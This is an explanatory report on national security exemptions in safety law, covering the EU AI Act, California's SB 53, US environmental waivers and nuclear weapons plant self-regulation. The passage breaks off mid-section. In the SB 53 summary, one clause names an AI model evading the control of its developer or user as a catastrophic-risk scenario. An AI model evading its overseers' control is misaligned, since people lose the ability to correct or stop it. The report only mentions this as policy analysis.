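# National security exemptions in technology safety law and what they mean for AI risk

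## What is a national security exemption, and why do lawmakers grant one?

A national security exemption, also called a carve-out, is a rule that excludes defence, intelligence or national security activity from all or part of a safety law. Environmental, nuclear safety, data protection and AI laws all contain them. Some exclude the armed forces from a law completely, while others let an official suspend one requirement at one site for a year.

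The French company Mistral AI sells its models for both civilian and military use. One customer is Synapse, whose medical software gives doctors recommendations for individual patients. About 300 hospitals and over 30% of French general practitioners rely on the software, according to Mistral AI's *Synapse Medicine* (2026). Another customer is the French Ministry of the Armed Forces. Marchandon (2026) reported in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* that the ministry announced a deal in January 2026 giving the forces and bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission access to Mistral's models. The company said it would fine-tune models (train them further) on defence data. The contract runs for three years and includes intelligence processing, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*.

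The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers the hospital sale but not the army's use. If the hospital's software counts as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment, the Act can class its AI as high-risk, and the supplier then has duties such as risk management and quality control. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties until 2 August 2028. Under *Recital 24*, a passage in the Act's preamble, a supplier that markets one system for both civilian and military purposes must still make it comply, but the armed forces can use AI for military purposes without being subject to the Act. Any safety rules for a Mistral model in a French military headquarters must therefore come from the ministry itself, French law or international law.

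### The legal forms

Exemptions come in at least six forms, and a reader who searches a statute for the word "exemption" will miss most of them.

The AI Act's national security exemption is a scope exclusion, which means the law does not apply to the exempted activity. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

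California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models (AI models among the most capable of their time), excludes federal activity less visibly, through a definition. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The phrase generally means risk of mass death or comparable damage, but SB 53 sets the line at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading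 the control of its developer or user.

One of the exceptions in SB 53 is "lawful activity of the federal government", which legislators added by amendment, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A developer that sells to the Pentagon must therefore still follow the law, but its risk assessments can leave out whatever the Pentagon lawfully does with the model.

With a waiver, by contrast, the law applies until an official lifts it. Under the US Clean Air Act, the military must obey pollution rules like anyone else, but the President may exempt a particular source of emissions after finding that this is "in the paramount interest of the United States". The Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions for Military Activities in Federal Environmental Laws* (2002) lists similar clauses in most federal pollution statutes.

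Self-regulation means that the agency running a dangerous activity also sets and enforces its safety rules. The Pentagon, for example, wrote its own ethical principles for AI in 2020 and its own directive on autonomous weapons. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* calls both "self-imposed regulation".

The remaining two forms keep the safety duty but make it harder to enforce. One is permission to withhold information. SB 53, for example, lets developers redact parts of their published safety documents to protect national security. The other is immunity from lawsuits, which stops injured people from recovering damages. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, legal protections designed for traditional military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail, even if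 the companies should have foreseen the risk.

These forms can combine. A safety law can apply to a defence contractor in full and still have little effect if the contractor's reports are secret and the courts dismiss claims from anyone it harms.

### Four questions for comparing exemptions

The form of an exemption gives only a rough idea of how much danger it allows. When comparing exemptions, it helps to ask who decides that each one applies, how long it applies, who can review the decision, and what rules apply instead.

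Laws differ widely in who decides whether to exempt an activity. Under the Clean Air Act, the President decides. The Endangered Species Act gives the decision to a committee, but the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. So in practice, the head of the department most likely to want an exemption can decide alone. Under the AI Act, no one has to grant an exemption. The supplier or agency first judges whether its own purpose qualifies, and a regulator who disagrees has to contest that judgment afterwards.

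Duration varies just as much. Most of the pollution waivers lapse after a year unless the President makes a new determination, while the AI Act's exclusion lasts as long as the purpose stays military. Expiry dates seem to limit the use of waivers somewhat. *Military Training* (2008), a report by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that the Pentagon had seldom used the case-by-case waivers and called the process onerous, partly because it had to keep reapplying. The Pentagon asked Congress for standing exemptions instead.

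Judicial review can fail even where a law plainly applies. In 1971 a federal appeals court held that the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, covered an underground nuclear test. The judges saw serious questions about the adequacy of the government's study but declined to stop the test, citing national security and foreign policy. Ten years later, in a case about a Navy project in Hawaii, the Supreme Court accepted that classification can prevent courts from reviewing whether an agency has complied with the Act. The Congressional Research Service cites both rulings as limits on the Act, which has no general defence exemption.

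The last question, about substitute rules, probably matters most. An exemption backed by an equally strict substitute leaves little gap. For example, when the President exempts a military site from the federal law on cleaning up hazardous waste, Congress has said it intends the cleanup to go ahead "as expeditiously as practicable". *Recital 24* of the AI Act refers to public international law for military AI and to each country's "specific national rules" for national security work, but the Act sets no minimum for how strict those rules must be.

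### Why lawmakers grant exemptions, and the objections

Lawmakers and defence ministries give four main reasons for national security exemptions. Each has some merit but tends to justify a narrower exemption than the one lawmakers write.

Secrecy is the most intuitive reason for an exemption. Safety laws work largely by requiring people to write down what could go wrong and show it to someone else, and a hostile government would also want to read those documents. The usual reply is that this justifies restricting who sees a document, which is a much smaller step than removing the duty to write it. US environmental rules already make this distinction. An agency planning a classified project prepares an impact statement but may keep it from the public. SB 53 has a similar safeguard. A developer that redacts a passage must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as security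 permits, and keep the full version for five years.

Secrecy can also extend from the activity to the rules themselves, and outsiders cannot check an exemption from a rule they cannot read. In October 2026 the Trump administration was using an unpublished framework for AI models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, pointed out that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

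The readiness argument for exemptions is that safety rules get in the way of training and fighting. Congress wrote exemptions into environmental statutes so that compliance would not restrict military training enough to compromise national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions from Environmental Law for the Department of Defense (DOD)*. A common objection is that the military asserts this harm more often than it documents it, but GAO auditors did find interference when they visited 17 training sites. Marines at Camp Pendleton in California planted flags to represent foxholes because digging real ones on the beach would have damaged habitat and cultural sites. Commanders at Fort Irwin planned exercises around areas closed to protect desert tortoises.

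But the readiness data for active-duty combat units did not confirm that environmental law hampered readiness overall, and the Pentagon offered no specific examples to support three further exemptions it wanted. This is decent evidence against the broad claim, but the auditors noted that the military's reporting system did not systematically record how environmental limits affected training ranges, so it could have missed real harm to readiness. The Pentagon later told GAO that it had made no new requests of this kind and did not expect to make any.

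The third reason is that the legislature may lack the power to regulate defence. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and Recital 24 of the AI Act cites that article as part of the basis for the Act's exclusion. A US state has limited power over the federal government, which may be why California wrote its own exception.

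EU judges have read the treaty more narrowly than governments have. In 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a national security purpose alone "cannot render EU law inapplicable". In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou interprets the court's 2020 *La Quadrature du Net* ruling to mean that the treaty protects only what governments do themselves, and that EU law applies once a state imposes duties on private companies in a field EU law touches. The AI Act excludes military and security work "regardless of the type of entity" doing it, including private companies, so its exclusion arguably goes further than the treaty requires or the court would allow. A legal opinion in the later *Elisa Eesti* case, about telecoms network equipment, takes the same approach. According to Mondaq's *EU court to clarify EU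 boundaries on national security measures*, the opinion's test requires the state to show a risk that is "genuine, present, and sufficiently serious", and a general suspicion about where the equipment came from is not enough.

Finally, lawmakers say that other oversight already exists. *Recital 24* presents international law as the "more appropriate" framework for AI in the use of lethal force. That is reasonable for deciding whom a weapon may target, but much less obviously so for a model that leaks or helps an insider make a pathogen, since the law of armed conflict was never meant to regulate product safety. That other oversight may address a different danger, or may leave the operator supervising itself.

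Some laws already test whether another set of rules is an adequate substitute. Under SB 53, California may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own only if the federal rule is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and it must withdraw the acceptance if that stops being true. Similarly, the EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows relief from some high-risk duties where another EU product law protects people at least as well. The amendment applies this test to civilian products and leaves the defence exclusion unchanged.

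### Four effects on where the danger sits

Critics of exemptions often say that danger "moves" into the exempt sector. Four different things can create that impression, and some are worse than others.

Sheltering is the simplest effect of an exemption. Activity that was already in the defence sector stays there and keeps its weaker safeguards, without the improvements the law would have required.

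Relocation means moving activity into the exempt sector, or relabelling it as defence work, because the rules there are lighter. An AI developer might run its riskiest experiments under a defence contract to avoid reporting on them. This is the more troubling case because the safety law itself makes the exempt sector more dangerous. Vogiatzoglou doubts that the AI Act will cause much relocation. A company that sells to both police and intelligence agencies would have to build two versions of its system, one compliant and one not, and the Act's basic requirements are light enough that avoiding them may not be worthwhile. This reasoning applies better to commercial suppliers than to a government willing to fund its own model.

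When a safety law exempts defence, defence's share of total risk rises as the regulated sectors become safer, even if no risky activity moves into defence. This effect, called residual concentration, is easy to mistake for relocation, where risky activity does move into the exempt sector. If defence ends up with most of the remaining risk but total risk has fallen, the law has partly worked.

Officials or companies may also stretch an exemption made for defence to cover civilian activity. Civil society groups fear this will happen with the AI Act, and Verfassungsblog gives border management as an example. EU countries share no common definition of national security. The Court of Justice distinguishes it from ordinary public security by how serious and immediate the threat is, which a supplier can hardly know when it puts a product on the market. The distinction is even harder to maintain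 for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. For this reason, the Atlantic Council calls the boundaries of exemptions "porous" at best.

Telling these effects apart takes evidence from before and after a law came into force. If work relocates, new activity should appear in the exempt sector after the civilian rules tighten. The evidence is stronger if that activity involves people or projects the rules used to cover. Under sheltering, the same work continues in the same places. A rise in the defence sector's share of accidents is consistent with relocation, sheltering or residual concentration, so it does little to distinguish them without figures for the total number of accidents. Defence records would be the most useful, but defence programmes tend to publish less about their accidents than civilian ones do.

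## What did military exemptions in environmental law allow, and where did pollution gather?

US presidents have been able to exempt military sites from pollution law since the 1970s, but for most of that time they rarely did. Military sites became heavily polluted anyway, mostly because of military activity before the laws existed and because it is hard for one part of government to punish another. Since 2025 the Trump administration has used national security waivers on a much larger scale, mainly for civilian industry.

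### How the waivers work

The other main federal pollution laws follow the Clean Air Act's design. They require federal agencies to follow federal, state and local rules, including procedural ones such as permit requirements. The President can waive those rules for a particular site, usually for a year at a time.

The Congressional Research Service points out that none of the laws gives criteria for deciding when a waiver is justified, so the President has wide discretion. Congress did exclude a few rules from these waivers. For example, the general Clean Air Act waiver does not cover the standards for new industrial sources, and the Clean Water Act waiver does not cover limits on toxic discharges. Both Acts are looser about weapons, aircraft and other "uniquely military" equipment, letting the President exempt whole classes of it and requiring reconsideration only every three years.

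The table below draws mainly on Congressional Research Service summaries. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) governs hazardous waste. CERCLA, often called the Superfund law, governs the cleanup of contaminated sites.

| Law | Legal test | Who decides | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, most rules | "Paramount interest of the United States" | President | One year, renewable |
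| Clean Air Act, hazardous pollutants | Technology to comply is not available, and the exemption is in the national security interest | President | Two years, renewable |
| Clean Water Act | "Paramount interest of the United States" | President | One year, renewable |
| RCRA | "Paramount interest of the United States" | President | One year, renewable |
| CERCLA | Necessary to protect national security interests | President, for Defense and Energy Department sites only | One year, renewable |
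| Endangered Species Act | Necessary for reasons of national security | Secretary of Defense makes the finding, and a committee must then grant the exemption | No fixed end |

As written, the waiver for hazardous air pollutants is the hardest to justify using, because it is the only one with a test of technical feasibility.

### Why states could not fine federal polluters

Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, no one can sue or fine the federal government without its consent, and US courts read that consent narrowly. This weakens the government's duty to comply with environmental law, because a breach may go unpunished.

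The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to pollution in *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992). Ohio wanted penalties for past violations of hazardous waste and water pollution law at Fernald, a federal uranium plant that supplied the nuclear weapons programme. The Court held that Congress had consented to coercive fines, which push an agency to obey a court order, but not to punitive fines for violations already committed. A federal site that broke these laws therefore owed the state no penalties for violations committed before a court ordered it to stop, although a private plant would have owed them for the same conduct.

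Congress responded within six months with the Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992, which waived immunity from both sorts of fine under RCRA and gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to issue orders against other federal agencies. The Act covered only hazardous waste and did not change the Clean Water Act, so the Court's ruling continued to block punitive fines for water pollution.

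The 1992 Act also required the EPA to decide when military munitions become hazardous waste. Under the rules the agency finished in 1997, a shell fired on a range counts as waste only once someone removes it from where it landed. Unexploded shells can therefore lie on an operating range for decades without triggering the disposal rules. This exemption is part of the definition of waste, so unlike a waiver, it needs no presidential finding and never expires.

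### Groom Lake

The best-known military waiver concerns a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, known as Area 51. In 1994 former workers and the widow of one of them brought two lawsuits under RCRA. In one, they accused the Air Force of illegally storing, treating and disposing of hazardous waste, and asked the court to stop it from burning waste near the base. In the other, they accused the EPA of failing to inspect the base and publish its findings.

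The EPA then inspected the base between December 1994 and March 1995 and gave its report to Nevada officials with the right security clearances. This met the duty to inspect, but the government also had a duty to publish the report. The trial judge ruled that RCRA made no exception for classified reports, so only a presidential exemption could keep this one secret. President Clinton granted one in 1995.

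His waiver lifted requirements only where compliance would disclose classified information to unauthorised people, and the rules on storing and burning waste still applied. President Carter had gone much further in 1980, when he exempted Fort Allen in Puerto Rico from RCRA and other environmental laws altogether.

The case against the Air Force failed for a different reason. The Secretary of the Air Force invoked the state secrets privilege, a common-law rule that lets the government withhold military secrets from a court. The government argued that the privilege covered any evidence tending to confirm or disprove that the base had hazardous waste, which left the workers unable to prove even the first element of their claim. They replied that Congress had displaced the older privilege by giving the President a specific way to protect secrets under RCRA, the waiver power. Rymer (1998), writing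 for the appeals court in *Kasza v. Browner*, rejected that argument because the waiver changes what a site must do, whereas the privilege controls what evidence can be used in court.

So the waste rules applied at Groom Lake, and inspectors had visited, but no outsider could show in court whether the Air Force had broken the law. The waiver itself may have allowed very little extra danger if the EPA and the cleared Nevada officials did their jobs, but the public cannot check whether they did.

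The one-year limit had little effect here. President Bush issued the waiver again in White House memoranda of 2001, 2002 and 2003. The operative wording hardly changed, and each memorandum still named the two lawsuits, years after the appeals court had ruled on them.

### What the Pentagon asked for next

From 2002 the Pentagon asked Congress for standing exemptions from parts of six environmental laws. Congress granted three, all to do with wildlife.

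The exemption for migratory birds came first, in 2002, after a court ruled that federal agencies needed permits for killing birds unintentionally. Congress exempted military training while the Interior Department wrote new rules. Those rules, finished in 2007, allow accidental killing as long as the Pentagon takes steps to limit serious harm to a species. The Interior Department can withdraw permission if the Pentagon does not take those steps.

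In 2003 Congress exempted some military land from habitat protection. The Interior Department may leave a base's land out of the "critical habitat" it designates for an endangered species if the base has a management plan that benefits that species. The base must still follow the rest of the Endangered Species Act.

The third exemption, from the Marine Mammal Protection Act, was the broadest, allowing the Secretary of Defense to exempt an activity for "national defense" after consulting other departments. By 2008 the Pentagon had used it twice for naval sonar, which environmental groups say harms whales, first for six months and then for two years. Opponents of the sonar sued under other statutes, and in January 2008 President Bush also exempted the Navy's exercises from the Coastal Zone Management Act.

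Congress refused the other three requests every year through the budget for fiscal 2008. Two of them, under RCRA and CERCLA, would have written the munitions rule into statute and extended it, so that munitions on an operating range counted neither as solid waste nor as a release of pollution. Some members of Congress, states and environmental groups feared that states could no longer check whether contamination was spreading off the ranges, and that citizens could no longer sue to force a cleanup. The third request would have exempted the military for three years from regional air-quality limits when it moved operations into an area with poor air. Opponents of all three stressed human health, which probably explains why these requests failed while the wildlife ones succeeded.

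As the previous section described, GAO found individual disruptions to training but no sign in the data that environmental law had hurt readiness overall. It also looked for harm from the exemptions Congress had granted. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO's 2008 report identified no case in which the bird or habitat exemptions had damaged the environment, while the effects of the marine mammal exemption were still unknown. The finding relied on what regulators had noticed, so it is only modestly reassuring. Still, the bird and habitat exemptions both came with substitute duties, while the marine mammal exemption was much more open-ended.

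### Where the pollution is

The military owns a large share of the most contaminated land in the United States. In 2010 GAO counted 141 Defense Department installations among the 1,620 sites on the EPA's priority list for Superfund cleanup, or about 9%. GAO put the federal government's environmental liabilities, the estimated future cost of cleaning up its own contamination, at $447 billion in fiscal 2016. The Energy Department, which inherited the nuclear weapons plants, accounted for 83% of that and the Defense Department for 14%.

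These figures are weak evidence about exemptions. GAO traced much of the Pentagon's contamination to the years before Congress passed the main environmental laws in the 1970s and 1980s, when private companies also faced few rules. Because those laws did not yet exist, the figures do not suggest that anyone moved waste onto bases to escape them. The figures do show how slowly a powerful agency can respond once a law applies. Eleven of the listed installations had gone ten years or more without signing the cleanup agreement with the EPA that CERCLA requires.

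A better test is to compare public and private facilities that do the same job under the same law. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, did this for power plants, hospitals and water utilities. They expected public bodies to comply less, for two reasons. A company can often pass the cost of compliance on to customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to pay for it. Regulators also have less leverage over public bodies, because fines fall on the taxpayers whom regulators are supposed to protect, and the EPA cannot realistically shut down the Navy.

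The air pollution data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and the drinking water data covered 4,277 utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. The statistical models adjusted for features of the facility, such as its size, and for past violations, local poverty and unemployment, and differences between states and years.

Public power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely to be breaking Clean Air Act rules in a given year, relative to the average rate, and about 20% more likely to be "high-priority violators", a label for serious and often persistent breaches. Violations were uncommon, so each gap was only about one percentage point. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations, such as exceeding a contaminant limit, and 29% more monitoring violations, such as missing a test. The monitoring result may be more informative,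 because missed tests mostly reflect management, whereas a utility can exceed a contaminant limit because its source water is bad.

The results on punishment were less consistent. Public facilities that violated the Clean Air Act were about 20% less likely than private ones to be fined, but almost as likely to face some kind of sanction. Regulators also seemed to take formal action less often against public water utilities, though that difference was not statistically significant.

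It is uncertain how far this applies to military bases. Only 137 of the 4,329 public facilities in the sample, about 3%, were federal, and most were local. When Konisky and Teodoro examined levels of government separately, federal facilities still violated both laws more often than private ones, but the enforcement results were mixed. The Clean Air Act gap also lost statistical significance when they added every other type of large facility. The study did not measure the gap at military bases, but it could easily be wider there because bases have more political weight and more secrets than a town's water utility.

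Later work complicates the claim that regulators have little leverage over public bodies. Earnhart and Jacobson, in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, studied water pollution from facilities including publicly owned treatment works. They suggest that non-financial and institutional pressures may make public managers respond more strongly when a regulator steps in. If they are right, the larger problem is that regulators hold back from enforcement, and it would be a mistake to exempt public bodies on the grounds that penalties do not work on them.

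The EU's Seveso III directive of 2012, which makes operators of hazardous chemical sites plan for major accidents, goes further than a waiver by excluding military establishments, installations and storage facilities entirely. The previous directive had the same exclusion in July 2011, when explosives stored in the open at a naval base in Cyprus blew up, killing 13 people and wrecking the island's largest power station. The damage went far beyond the base, though Seveso's rules might not have prevented the explosion.

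### Civilian plants as a national security matter

Congress created the hazardous air pollutant waiver in 1970, in what is now section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act, but no president used it until 2025. That March, the Trump administration invited companies to request exemptions by email. According to ProPublica's *Trump exempted some of the nation’s biggest polluters from air quality rules*, which drew on at least 3,000 pages of the correspondence, the White House did not seek advice from EPA scientists before approving requests. ProPublica later reported that the administration had exempted about 200 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico by mid-July 2026.

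Most of the facilities were coal power plants and medical sterilisers. One, a Pennsylvania power station, burns coal waste and uses much of its electricity to mine bitcoin. Its manager wrote that low compliance costs were important "for the security of the United States", and approval came 11 days later.

Whether this stretches the clause depends partly on how one reads it. The clause has never been limited to military sites, so exempting a civilian plant is not in itself a misuse. There is also a real security argument for some of these industries, since an army needs chemicals and copper, and losing a key supplier in wartime would matter. In the July 2025 proclamation *Regulatory Relief for Certain Stationary Sources to Promote American Chemical Manufacturing Security*, President Trump described domestic production as essential to military readiness and public health.

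But the way the administration used the clause suggests that nobody weighed the security value of each plant. The 2025 exemptions covered a third of all coal-fired power plants, nearly half of the commercial sterilisation industry and every coke oven operator, according to *A Free Pass to Polluters* by NRDC, an environmental group that is suing over the exemptions. One exemption went to a plant in Alabama that may not exist. The case that the exemptions met the technology test looks no stronger. The White House said the rules required equipment that did not exist, but several utilities had said publicly that they were already installing controls to meet the rules.

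The harm is harder to measure. About 250,000 people live within a mile of an exempted facility, and the EPA had expected its rule for copper smelters to cut their emissions of toxic metals, mainly lead and arsenic, by nearly half. NRDC also blames the exemptions for a surge in pollution from coal plants. A direct effect is doubtful because the plants did not have to meet the new limits until July 2027, and Trump (2025), the April proclamation for the coal industry, set the exemption to run from then until July 2029. However, some owners may have put off buying equipment in the meantime.

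Coal plants had been exempted from new mercury and air toxics standards for up to two years, but in February 2026 the administration rolled back those standards. ProPublica described this as making the exemptions effectively permanent. Community and environmental groups have sued five times. As of May 2026, the administration was asking the court to dismiss four consolidated cases, arguing that the groups had no standing to sue.

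### Oil drilling and the Endangered Species Act

On 31 March 2026 the Endangered Species Committee, nicknamed the "God Squad", exempted oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico from the Endangered Species Act. It had granted only two exemptions before, in 1979 and 1992, neither for national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026).

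An ordinary applicant must show, among other things, that no reasonable alternative exists and that the project's benefits outweigh those of other options. The Endangered Species Committee (2026) concluded that none of these tests applied once the Secretary of Defense had made a security finding. The Congressional Research Service considers the statute unclear on this point. The exemption covers existing leases and any issued through 2029, and a lease can run for about 40 years.

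The Secretary of Defense argued that endangered species lawsuits under the Act itself could halt Gulf drilling, which would disrupt military operations and help Iran and Russia. A prolonged shutdown of Gulf oil could plausibly affect the armed forces, but there had been no shutdown. In 2024 a court struck down the federal analysis of how drilling affects protected species, but officials issued a replacement in May 2025, before any gap opened, and the companies were following the protective measures it required. In a complaint from the legal group Earthjustice, opponents argue that the Secretary's finding offered no evidence of a conflict between species protection and drilling, only the possibility that a court might order a halt. On the facts so far, their argument is stronger than the Secretary's.

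The 2025 analysis had found that, without precautions, the drilling could threaten the survival of the Rice's whale, of which an estimated 51 remain. Federal agencies no longer have to ensure that the work does not jeopardise a protected species, and killing a protected animal during the work no longer violates the Act. The committee did keep the protective measures that it regarded as part of the drilling programme.

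The Justice Department argued that the Center for Biological Diversity had challenged the committee's decision in the wrong court, because only appeals courts can review such decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘God Squad’ Species Case Filed in the Wrong Court, DOJ Argues* (2026). In June a judge dismissed a separate challenge to the 2025 analysis as moot, according to Farah's *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis after ‘God Squad’* (2026). The exemption therefore also ended a dispute about whether the government's science was adequate. A fourth suit over Gulf drilling failed in November, according to WORLD's *Court kills fourth lawsuit challenging Gulf oil drilling* (2026).

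The same clause could apply to much more than oil. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress consider whether a future administration could use it for water supply projects or commercial fishing, and whether to define "national security" in the Act.

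## What happened when nuclear weapons plants regulated themselves?

For about forty years, the federal agency that owned the US nuclear weapons plants also set their safety rules. The plants left contamination that is among the most expensive in the country to clean up. Lawsuits and a criminal investigation brought the plants under outside environmental law in the 1980s, but the Energy Department still regulates nuclear safety at its own sites. Since 2025 the Trump administration has used that authority to approve private start-ups' reactors, which would normally need a licence from a separate regulator.

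### One agency as owner and regulator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear technology a government monopoly under a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission owned the weapons plants, hired contractors to run them and wrote their safety rules. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build power reactors and told the Commission to both license the reactors and promote the industry.

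Critics thought no agency could do both jobs well, and in 1974 Congress split the Commission up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began licensing civilian reactors in 1975. The weapons plants went to the agency that became the Energy Department in 1977. They got no outside regulator for nuclear safety, so the people responsible for meeting production targets also decided what was safe. There was a case for this arrangement, since production was secret and an outside regulator might have halted it during the Cold War.

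Congress did give the NRC authority over a few of the department's own reactors, including any it runs to show that a design is suitable for commercial use. The argument over the start-ups is now mainly about that provision.

### Hanford and Rocky Flats

Hanford, in Washington state, produced plutonium from 1944 until the late 1980s. Its operators discharged more than 400 billion gallons of contaminated liquid into the soil. They stored the most radioactive waste, about 56 million gallons of it, in 177 underground tanks, and about a million gallons leaked. In 2022 the Energy Department estimated that the remaining cleanup would cost roughly $300 billion to $640 billion.

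Some of the releases were deliberate. In December 1949, in an experiment later called the Green Run, Hanford's operators released several thousand curies of radioactive iodine, partly to test equipment for detecting Soviet plutonium production. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released fewer than 30 curies of it. People living near Hanford learned of the Green Run only in 1986, when the Department of Energy released thousands of pages of old records.

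Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons from 1952. It had serious plutonium fires in 1957 and 1969. After the second fire, independent scientists found plutonium in the soil outside the fence. Most of it had leaked from drums of waste oil that the plant had stored in the open for years.

Not all of this can be blamed on self-regulation. As on military bases, much of the dumping came before the main environmental laws. Hanford also dissolved used fuel in acid to extract plutonium, which power stations don't do, so comparing the two is misleading. A better comparison is West Valley in New York, where a private company did this commercially from 1966 to 1972 under a federal licence and also left a cleanup costing billions of dollars. But that licence came from the old Atomic Energy Commission, so West Valley doesn't show how an independent regulator would have done.

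Hanford's record after Congress passed those laws is better evidence, and it is an example of sheltering. The site kept discharging untreated liquid into the ground until the mid-1990s, and stopped only after the Department of Energy signed a 1989 cleanup agreement with Washington state and the EPA.

### How outside law reached the plants

The legal change began at Y-12, a weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In May 1983 the Energy Department admitted that the plant had released about two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977. Two environmental groups sued under the hazardous waste law (RCRA) and water pollution law.

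The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the federal hazardous waste law, does not apply to activities covered by the Atomic Energy Act where the two laws are inconsistent. The Department of Energy read this as exempting the whole weapons complex, and also argued that compliance could expose classified information. In April 1984, a federal court in Tennessee rejected the broad reading in *LEAF v. Hodel*. According to the summary in Environmental Law Reporter's *Legal Envtl. Assistance Found. v. Hodel* (1984), the judge ruled that RCRA applied to the Y-12 weapons plant wherever the two laws were consistent, and found that the department had broken water pollution law by discharging pollutants without a permit.

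The ruling left much self-regulation in place. Two months earlier, the Department of Justice (1984) had concluded that a state could not block a weapons plant by refusing a permit over a hazardous waste rule that conflicted with the Atomic Energy Act. The Supreme Court had held in 1976 that the Clean Water Act did not let the EPA regulate radioactive material covered by the Atomic Energy Act. Under a 1987 federal rule, the EPA and the states regulated the hazardous chemicals in mixed waste, while the Department of Energy kept control of the radioactive part.

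Even so, the plants now had to obey a law with criminal penalties. On 6 June 1989 more than 70 agents from the FBI and the EPA raided Rocky Flats, looking for evidence of environmental crimes. Plutonium work stopped later that year and never resumed. In 1992 Rockwell, the contractor that had run the plant, pleaded guilty to ten offences under hazardous waste and water pollution law and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals. The cleanup finished in 2005 and cost about $7 billion.

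After the raid, the department was still contesting how far the law reached. In April 1990 a Colorado court ruled that RCRA covered wastes stored at Rocky Flats, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1990). If hazardous waste was mixed with other waste, the law covered the whole mixture, so mixing was not a way around it. Two years later, Congress exposed federal sites to fines for breaking hazardous waste law.

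### A safety board that can only recommend

None of this gave the plants an outside regulator for nuclear safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and accidental chain reactions. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can inspect plants, hold hearings, demand documents and station its own inspectors at a site. It can also send the Secretary of Energy recommendations, which the Secretary must publicly accept or reject. But the Board cannot issue orders, impose fines or close a plant.

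The Board's public warnings have still had some success in getting the department to act, though often slowly. In 1994 the Board warned about dangerous materials left over when weapons production stopped, including used fuel corroding in old pools near the Columbia River at Hanford. The department accepted the recommendation but did not finish removing the fuel until 2004. In 2011 the Board found that the safety culture at Hanford's new waste treatment plant was flawed and that managers discouraged staff from raising technical concerns. The department also accepted the Board's recommendation on this.

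The Board depends heavily on information that the department controls. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting what the Board could see, and Congress responded by strengthening the Board's legal right to access. The dispute has since returned. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the Board's chair had complained to Congress over the summer about access to the Nevada nuclear site, saying the department had refused to provide unredacted reports, operational databases and schedules of highly hazardous activities.

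By August 2026 the Board had only one member and, without a quorum, could not issue formal recommendations, according to *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), an appeal on the anti-nuclear website nuclear-news. The appeal blamed both Democratic and Republican administrations for not filling the seats. The Board's inspectors can keep working, but the Board has lost its only formal power to oblige the Secretary to respond. The appeal also reported restrictions at Los Alamos, where the department is increasing production of plutonium cores.

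Government auditors found that staff cuts had also reduced the department's internal oversight of nuclear material security, Newhouse (2026) reported in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the department's weapons programme, had lost more staff than it had recently hired.

In August 2026 the department also revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four more, under an initiative called Project Velocity. The changes cover weapons production plants as well as laboratories. *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the department presented them as a way to streamline oversight and strengthen national security work. In a November letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers objected that the changes eliminated standardised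 reporting of incidents and injuries, and asked the department's inspector general to investigate. If they are right about the reporting, it will be harder to tell whether the other changes made the plants less safe.

### Private reactors under the Energy Department

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed several executive orders on nuclear power. One of them, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), directed the Energy Department to approve at least three reactors outside its national laboratories. The goal was for all three to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026.

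The order avoids NRC licensing by classifying the reactors as research reactors. In it, the president finds that an advanced reactor is for research purposes and does not demonstrate commercial suitability if it is built under the department's control and does not sell electricity. On this reading, the NRC's authority over demonstration reactors does not apply. The order also relies on a clause of the Atomic Energy Act about reactors built "under contract with and for the account of" the department, even though private investors are paying for these reactors.

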